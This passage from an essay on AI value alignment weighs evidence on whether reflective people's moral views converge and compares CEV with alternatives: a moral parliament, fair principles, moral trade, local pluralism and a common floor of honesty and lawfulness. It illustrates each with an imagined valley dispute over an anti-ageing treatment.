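Professional philosophers come somewhat closer to meeting the criterion's conditions, since they have spent years on each other's arguments. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey aimed at 7,685 philosophers around the world who publish in English or teach in English-speaking countries. In late 2020, 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some chose more than one answer, and others gave their own.

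| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Abortion in the first three months | permissible 82%, impermissible 13% |
| Capital punishment | impermissible 75%, permissible 18% |
| Eating animals and animal products | both permissible 48%, animal products only 27%, neither 18% |
| Whether there are moral truths | realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| What makes a life go well | a list of objective goods 53%, getting what one wants 19%, good experiences 13% |
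| General theory of ethics | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |

The last row shows how philosophers divide among theories based on good character, duties, and the results of actions. If long study drew people towards one of these theories, that theory should be ahead by now, but none is. Yet large majorities agree about abortion and capital punishment, which suggests that people can reach the same verdict from different theories. An AI would find more agreement by looking for shared verdicts than by looking for a shared theory. It would still find little agreement on eating animals, a practical question that affects billions of creatures.

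Philosophers' views do not seem to be changing much, either. Bourget and Chalmers ran a similar survey in 2009 and compared the answers of people who took part both times. Support for most answers rose or fell by less than two percentage points. Some philosophers may have changed their minds in opposite directions and cancelled each other out, but the group came no closer to agreement after eleven more years of professional argument. Specialising in the subject also makes little difference to views on whether eating meat is wrong. About 45% of all respondents thought it was, compared with 49% of those who specialise in normative ethics, the study of what people ought to do.

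About 70% of those who answered also thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, while 19% thought they cannot. Most philosophers would therefore not accept the assumption Smith's early argument about rational agents seemed to require, that a lasting disagreement proves somebody has reasoned badly.

Neither the agreement nor the disagreement should be taken at face value. Academic philosophers build their reputations partly by objecting to each other, which may keep disputes going after outsiders would have settled them. Their agreement may come from similar backgrounds. Nearly half of the participants were American, and 1,430 of the 1,785 described themselves as belonging to the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English-speaking universities. A majority against capital punishment in such a group might reflect the strength of the arguments,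 or only the sort of people who become professors. Bourget and Chalmers themselves say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

### Experiments with discussion

Researchers can use experiments to try to change opinions as well as measure them. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts. The organisers then repeat the survey. A control group that did not attend shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. For a weekend or so, the participants know more and have to listen to one another, which is a small step towards the conditions described in CEV. In newer experiments, a language model does part of the moderator's work. It reads what each member of a group has written, drafts a statement that all of them might accept, and revises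 it after they criticise it.

Such experiments can show that information and discussion change people's minds without showing that their views converge. Suppose half the participants rate a policy at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 6. If discussion moves the first half to 4 and the second half to 8, everyone has changed their mind, but the two groups are as far apart as before.

When the members of a group move closer together, the cause may be particular to that group. Suppose twenty groups are chosen at random, so that they start out much alike, and in each one the members begin far apart and end close together. If all twenty groups finish near the same point, something they had in common probably moved them, such as the arguments or the briefing papers. If ten finish near 3 on a rating scale and ten near 7, the members of each group have converged on each other, perhaps because of who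 spoke first. The average disagreement within a group would fall just as much in both cases, so reporting only that figure would hide the difference.

Using a language model to draft statements for a group raises a further problem, because people can accept the same statement without agreeing. Everyone in a divided group might sign a sentence saying that the law should respect both liberty and safety, and a model can succeed by finding similarly vague wording. To see whether anyone's views had changed, the experimenter would have to ask each person privately, some weeks later, about particular cases that the statement left open. If one model drafted statements for every group, it could also push them all in the same direction, so matching results from different groups would be weaker evidence of convergence than they appeared.

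### What would count for and against convergence

Because the evidence is so indirect, both sides can explain away results that go against them. Defenders of convergence can say that any remaining disagreement would disappear with more reflection, and critics can attribute any agreement to conformity. Both sides could make the question testable by saying in advance which results would change their minds.

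The case for convergence would be much stronger if people from cultures with little contact began on opposite sides of a question, reflected separately and by different methods, and reached the same answer. They should have nothing to gain by agreeing, and should keep their answer when told, truthfully or not, that most other people had rejected it. Their views should also grow closer the longer they reflect. If they agreed quickly but later disagreed, the early agreement might only mean that they had not yet reflected long enough to diverge.

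Moral disagreement would count against convergence if it persisted among people who accepted the same facts and could each state the other side's case in terms that side approved. The evidence would be stronger if further reflection moved them further apart. Disagreement between people who have never heard each other's arguments is much weaker evidence, so the differences in moral views between Australia and Pakistan cannot settle whether moral views converge.

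Moral views may also converge on some questions and not on others. People might come to agree about slavery and torture but never about how to compare a long contented life with a short brilliant one. Tests of convergence should therefore take moral questions one at a time. If a designer learned that reflective people agree about torture, that would not justify assuming that they agree about how many people there should be.

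An advanced AI could run some of these tests using the simulated reflections that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. It could change a person's starting views, her advisers and the order in which she heard the arguments, and see which of her conclusions stayed the same. But because one system would run every simulation, an error in its model of human reasoning could make the conclusions agree, as it could with CEV.

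## Whether a collective choice can do without convergence

Anyone who builds a very powerful AI will give it some values, whether or not reflective people would agree on them. Designers who refuse to choose will get an AI that acts on whatever values its training happened to produce. A defender of the convergence criterion can therefore grant all three objections and ask the critics what they would do instead. Critics have several alternatives, but most also require some agreement.

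An imagined case can help compare them. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests that technology could free human lives from ageing and local accidents soon after superintelligence arrives. Longford and Ashby are two towns in the same valley. Most people in Longford want an AI to give everyone in the valley a treatment that does this. Most people in Ashby believe that a life should end in time to make room for the next generation, and they would hate to live beside people who never die. Lena lives in Ashby and wants the treatment. Everyone understands what it does, so better information would not settle the dispute.

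If the towns still disagreed after reflection, CEV would leave the question open. Waiting for convergence would then favour Ashby, because people would go on dying of old age in the meantime, which is what Ashby wants.

### Doing what is right

Bostrom's simplest alternative is to tell the AI to find out what is morally right and do it. This avoids the objection to majority votes, since no number of votes in Longford could make the treatment right. It also avoids Baum's three choices about whose values to count, how to measure them and how to combine them, unless the true morality requires counting people's values.

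The objection about moral progress is more serious. If there is no moral truth, the AI has nothing to find. Bostrom suggests that an AI that concludes there are probably no such truths should carry out CEV instead, or shut down. So for anyone who doubts moral realism, the proposal may lead back to the convergence criterion.

If there is a moral truth, what happens to Lena under the proposal depends on what that truth is. Perhaps each person ought to decide how long to live. Perhaps long life is so valuable that the AI should treat the people of Ashby against their will, or perhaps Ashby is right and Lena should die when her neighbours do. The proposal protects her autonomy only if autonomy is part of morality.

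The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that even someone who had found the true moral theory would have no reliable way to convince everyone else. He takes this from John Rawls, who held that people can reason well and still reach different views about how to live. An AI that acted on the true theory would impose it on those who rejected it, and Gabriel thinks this could become domination if the technology were powerful. He also doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth, because each of the main Western ones either has conclusions that most people find very hard to accept or leaves too much undecided.

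A moral realist can answer that the abolition of slavery also imposed a moral view on people who rejected it. This is fair, and Gabriel would also restrain some practices that are popular where they occur. But opponents of abolition could understand the argument for it and dispute it. People might be unable to do either with a superintelligence's moral theory.

In Bostrom's mixed version, the AI would follow CEV within the limits of what is morally permissible. Suppose it is wrong to refuse the treatment to an adult who asks for it, and also wrong to force it on anyone. Lena then gets the treatment, whatever Ashby thinks. But if it is permissible for a town to ban the treatment, the limits don't guarantee it to her, and the AI again has to look for coherence among people's wishes. The outcome therefore depends more on convergence when morality rules out fewer options.

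### A parliament of moral theories

An AI could also act without deciding which moral theory is true, by using the parliament that Bostrom suggested and Yudkowsky later adapted to human beings. In Bostrom's version, each theory has delegates in proportion to the AI's confidence in it. The delegates bargain under the same imaginary lottery as Yudkowsky's delegates, conceding issues that matter little under their theory in return for support on issues that matter more.

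Suppose the AI divides its confidence among three views about the treatment. The table shows how good each outcome is according to each view.

| View | Seats | Treat everyone | Treat those who ask | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life is always better | 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lives should come to an end | 30% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each person should choose | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a random delegate decided, there would be a 60% chance that the AI treated everyone, a 30% chance that it treated nobody, and a 10% chance that it treated those who asked. The expected score of this lottery is:

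- for the first view, 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.69;
- for the second view, 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35;
- for the third view, 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The option of treating those who ask scores 0.9, 0.5 and 1, so all the delegates prefer it to the lottery. Lena gets the treatment, although only a tenth of the delegates put her choice first. If the delegates had instead voted for their favourite outcomes, the AI would have treated all of Ashby by force.

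This result depends on the second view's score of 0.5. If that score were 0.2, delegates for that view would expect 0.32 from the lottery and would refuse the deal. The others would have to offer them something else, such as land for young families.

The parliament handles the majority objection fairly well, but the other two objections still apply. The seats stand for confidence that a theory is true, and someone who thinks moral decisions are choices has no such confidence to divide. No delegate speaks for Lena either, because the delegates represent theories, not people.

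The parliament still requires agreement on how to allocate its seats. Gabriel points out that a person who uses this method must still justify her conclusions to people who divide their confidence differently. Someone in Ashby who would give the second view 90% of the seats has no obvious reason to accept a parliament that reflects somebody else's confidence. Giving every human being a delegate would avoid that dispute, but it would again let fanatics gain concessions because they would like to create a hell.

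### Fair principles

Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles to govern AI rather than for the true morality. He starts from the premise that people are free and equal, and asks what principles they could agree on for AI while keeping all their other beliefs. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, in which people can accept the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of protecting people's welfare. Gabriel cites work that finds justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

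An overlapping consensus is still a form of convergence, but it covers only a few principles, is among people as they are now, and does not depend on moral progress. Gabriel argues that designers can only align an AI with beliefs about value, whether or not there are moral facts behind them, and that shared beliefs are useful because they help people cooperate.

In the valley, everyone might accept a right to life, but people in Longford would say it includes medicine against old age, and people in Ashby would say it only protects them from being killed. Gabriel recognises this kind of difficulty. Most people accept rights not to suffer violence, but such rights give an AI little guidance about what it should provide. Rights to goods and services would give it more guidance, but fewer people support them.

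Codes of AI ethics have the same weakness. A review of 84 documents, which Gabriel discusses, found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these words mean and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them. Such a consensus may be partly an agreement on words alone, and the people left out have not agreed to it.

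Gabriel's second approach is to ask what principles for AI people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, which here hides their moral beliefs as well as their place in society. He expects them to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want to keep some human control, because they would know they had lives of their own to lead. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off most.

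Someone who might turn out to be Lena has a strong reason to protect her choice, because Lena stands to lose her life. Many people would think it a smaller loss for her neighbours to lose a town in which every generation makes way for the next, though an elder of Ashby might not.

The veil produces agreement by hiding from people whatever sets them apart, including the convictions they disagree about. They then have no reason to choose differently, so one of them could choose for all. No actual person has made this agreement, and an Ashby elder may ask why it should bind her when it ignores her deepest convictions. The agreement under CEV is also hypothetical, and a dissenter can ask much the same about the choices of her extrapolated self.

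Gabriel also follows Rawls in accepting that a non-liberal society may live by principles its own members support, and Ashby could cite this to defend a ban. But Gabriel thinks designers may need to build in limits on oppressive or harmful practices, even if most of a society approves of them. Lena's case then depends on whether refusing her the treatment is oppressive, and the two towns would have to agree on that or accept someone's ruling.

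### Trade and division

People who want different things can sometimes all get most of what they want. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of what they call moral trade. Annie cares a lot about recycling, and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob starts to recycle in return for Annie's promise to stop littering, and both think the world is better for it.

The gains could be very large if people had whole galaxies to divide. Those who wanted a familiar kind of utopia could take the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible, could take the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get close to the best future it could imagine. Sometimes the same resources can even serve two goals. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

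Trade does not assume that moral views progress, and nobody has to win a vote. How well it would work in the valley depends on what the people of Ashby want. If they only want to grow old among others who do the same, each town can keep its own side of the river, and Lena can move to Longford. If they want a world in which nobody escapes death, every treated person in Longford is a loss to them, however far away. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar obstacle to trade between two groups that worship different gods. Either group would gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other group, because both care about worship and no single act can honour both gods.

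Bostrom and colleagues make a related proposal about sharing wealth. They imagine a world economy so large that 5% of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, that would take an output of about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, or roughly six doublings. In so rich a world, how generous the powerful were would matter less than whether they were generous at all. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. If other people oppose a value only because of the resources it would use, that value should get the tiny share needed to satisfy it.

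Lena's neighbours object to her living forever, not to the cost of her treatment, which might be almost nothing. Prude objected to Lewd's reading in much the same way, and epsilon-magnanimity covers only values that meet little opposition of this kind.

Another of their arguments helps her more. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, but control over one's own life is worth much more than control over a tenth person's life. Because nobody knows yet who will control advanced AI, most people have a selfish reason to support an arrangement that guarantees everyone some power over their own life.

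This argument doesn't require people to agree about morality or believe in moral progress. It will not persuade a zealot who cares as much about the tenth life as about the first, and it weakens as people find out who is likely to win. Bostrom and colleagues also hold that everyone whom developing superintelligence puts at risk should get a share of the benefits, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If Lena had her own share, she could bargain for herself instead of depending on Ashby.

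The outcome of any bargain depends on what each side would have without a deal. Under a standard rule called Nash bargaining, the two sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains from a deal. Suppose the valley has 100 equally good fields. If both towns would have nothing without a deal, each gets 50. But suppose that without a deal Longford would hold 60 fields and Ashby 10, and fighting would ruin the other 30. Longford then gets 75 and Ashby 25, because the product is largest when each gains 15 fields. Ashby gets less because it is weaker, even though nobody has outvoted it.

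Threats make this problem worse. A person who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover paid him. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that even a few such threats, if people carried them out, could destroy much of the future's value. They are not sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. They also point out that under majority rule, a majority could ban something it has no use for but a minority values highly, which would stop the minority from trading for it. So before the towns can trade, they need some agreement about who owns what, which threats to forbid, and what a majority may ban.

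### Many local arrangements

A more radical group of critics would give up the search for a common set of values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* that much work on AI alignment rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names.

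Leibo and colleagues compare the convergence axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace Euclid's axiom and get a different but consistent geometry, such as the geometry of a sphere. Leibo and colleagues try to work out an approach to AI safety that replaces convergence with the assumption that moral disagreement is permanent. A defender of convergence can reply that a surveyor cannot choose whether the earth is curved, and that whether moral views would converge is also a question of fact. Leibo and colleagues accept that research must settle whether long conversation leads people to the truth, and they think the evidence shows that many disagreements survive education and time to think. But that evidence comes from people who have done far less reflection than CEV supposes.

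They also overstate how much agreement CEV needs, since it can work with agreement on only a few matters. Their better criticism is that CEV puts what people would want under ideal conditions ahead of what they want now. They fear that any search for a single true vision will push aside people whose reasoning does not fit it.

Their alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. A society does not need shared values, on this view, if it has customs and institutions that keep its disagreements peaceful. An AI should behave in the way that suits its setting. A joke that is acceptable from an AI that helps comedy writers may be quite wrong from one that gives technical support. Leibo and colleagues make four recommendations:

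- AI systems should know a good deal about the setting in which they work.
- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use.
- The systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Many overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators, should share the decisions.

Longford's AI would then offer the treatment and Ashby's would not. This arrangement does not depend on moral progress, and neither town can outvote the other. Its effect on Lena is less clear. As the user, she has some authority over her AI, but her town does too, and none of the four recommendations settles whose authority should prevail. If the town's does, she is in the same position as the daughters in the three valleys who could not marry without their fathers' permission.

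The effects would also spread beyond the town. If people in Longford stop dying and keep having children, the town will need more of the valley's land and water every year. Leibo and colleagues expect communities to make claims on one another, and they rely on courts, legislatures and negotiation to handle the resulting conflicts. They would also let communities shape their AI only within "broader societal constraints", and would have the company that supplies the underlying model maintain basic safeguards. Somebody must decide what those constraints and safeguards are, and they would apply to both towns.

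### A common floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think AI should not adapt to local values this freely. They cite UNICEF's estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In those countries, an AI that took on local values would endorse hitting children. Kazeev and Phan would hold every AI to the same minimum standard, which they call a floor, and let it adapt only above that.

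The floor has one objective, competence, and three constraints, which are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence means solving the user's actual problem, and designers should judge it by results, not by whether the user is pleased. An AI may not tell a small lie to get a much better result, because the constraints rule out the lie before the AI compares results. If no useful answer satisfies all three constraints, the AI can refuse. Above the floor, it can adapt its language and manners to local custom, and its advice on questions where no outside standard shows that one side is right.

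No outside standard shows how long people should live, so an AI could give different advice in Longford and Ashby. The floor would still help Lena. If she asked Ashby's AI about the treatment, it could not tell her the treatment does not work, even to spare her a quarrel with her family. If a local law forbade it to discuss the treatment, it would interpret the law as narrowly as it could and, where legal, tell her that the law limited its answer. If the law required it to say that the treatment fails, it would stay silent if it could. If it could not stay silent, its developers would have to obey the law or leave Ashby.

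But if Ashby banned the treatment itself, the floor would work against her. A lawful AI would not help her evade the ban, and the majority that passed it would have decided the matter. Kazeev and Phan do not claim that every law is just. They use "the rule of law" to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone. A ban on the treatment for all residents of Ashby would meet that standard.

The floor also seems to exclude less than Kazeev and Phan suppose. They think it would keep an AI from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation. Yet by their own figures, parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an AI could help them do it without saying anything false. Physical punishment harms children's development, so competence might rule out such help. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which results count, and a parent's goal may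 be obedience. They say safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain. Those limits need some further basis, such as a view about children's rights, and people disagree about that too.

Kazeev and Phan defend the floor partly on the grounds that people need accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules for almost any purpose, and that these goals already have broad support across cultures. They argue that CEV presupposes part of the floor, since people who "knew more" and "thought faster" would be more accurate and competent. The two proposals differ over honesty, because an AI following CEV would tell kind lies if extrapolated humanity approved of them, while an AI with the floor would not. The floor therefore does not depend on moral progress, but it could preserve its designers' mistakes. To guard against this, Kazeev and Phan would publish each version with its reasons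 and let the public challenge it.

Critics of convergence disagree even about accuracy. Leibo and colleagues hold that standards of evidence vary between cultures as other norms do, while Kazeev and Phan hold that accuracy depends on what the world is like. Kazeev and Phan have the better case here, because whether the treatment stops ageing does not depend on which town tests it. Leibo and colleagues themselves accept that better information can resolve some disagreements.

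### Rules without shared beliefs

A defender of the convergence criterion may object that these critics reject convergence on values but still require it on procedures and limits. Leibo and colleagues reply that people can live under common rules without agreeing about them. A person who loses a lawsuit may accept the judgment because she thinks the court had the right to decide. Others obey laws they dislike because the state would force them to, as the American government did when it enforced school desegregation. Powerful people uphold rules that benefit them, and many people follow rules out of habit.

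This is a convincing account of how societies hold together. Longford and Ashby could live for centuries under a treaty that both disliked. But force and habit also kept slavery going for centuries, so a rule is not legitimate just because people comply with it. If the critics want an AI's rules to be legitimate as well as stable, they need at least some people to accept those rules for better reasons than fear.

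The reply also assumes that nobody has overwhelming power. Ashby and Longford each keep the treaty partly because the other could retaliate. An AI with a decisive lead would have nothing to fear from either town. Leibo and colleagues regard such a concentration of power as the fundamental danger, and they would rather prevent it than plan for it. Prevention would take wide cooperation, and they acknowledge that in worldwide efforts on AI safety, people disagree about acceptable costs and some countries want the benefits without contributing. Yudkowsky designed CEV for a world in which one system does get far ahead. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether that will happen, which is not a moral question.

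A pluralist who follows Gabriel can add that an agreement on a few rules is smaller than the one CEV looks for, and easier to check. Longford and Ashby can say whether they accept a common court, each for its own reasons, so nobody needs a superintelligence to predict what they would say after years of reflection. But an agreement among people as they are now will include their mistakes. Present communities could agree on rules for AI that ignore animals or digital minds. Unless the rules are easy to change, the argument from past moral error counts against them as it does against any fixed list of values.

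The people of the valley may not agree even on a procedure. If Longford is the larger town, its people will propose a vote of the whole valley. People in Ashby will propose that each town decide for itself, and Lena that each person should. Everyone can see what each procedure would lead to, so choosing one is nearly as hard as the original choice. They could begin with whatever would be easiest to reverse. This seems to favour letting Lena have the treatment for now, because she may be able to give it up later but cannot come back if she dies during the argument. People in Ashby will answer that a generation that never dies may never give up its land or its offices, which would be just as hard to undo.
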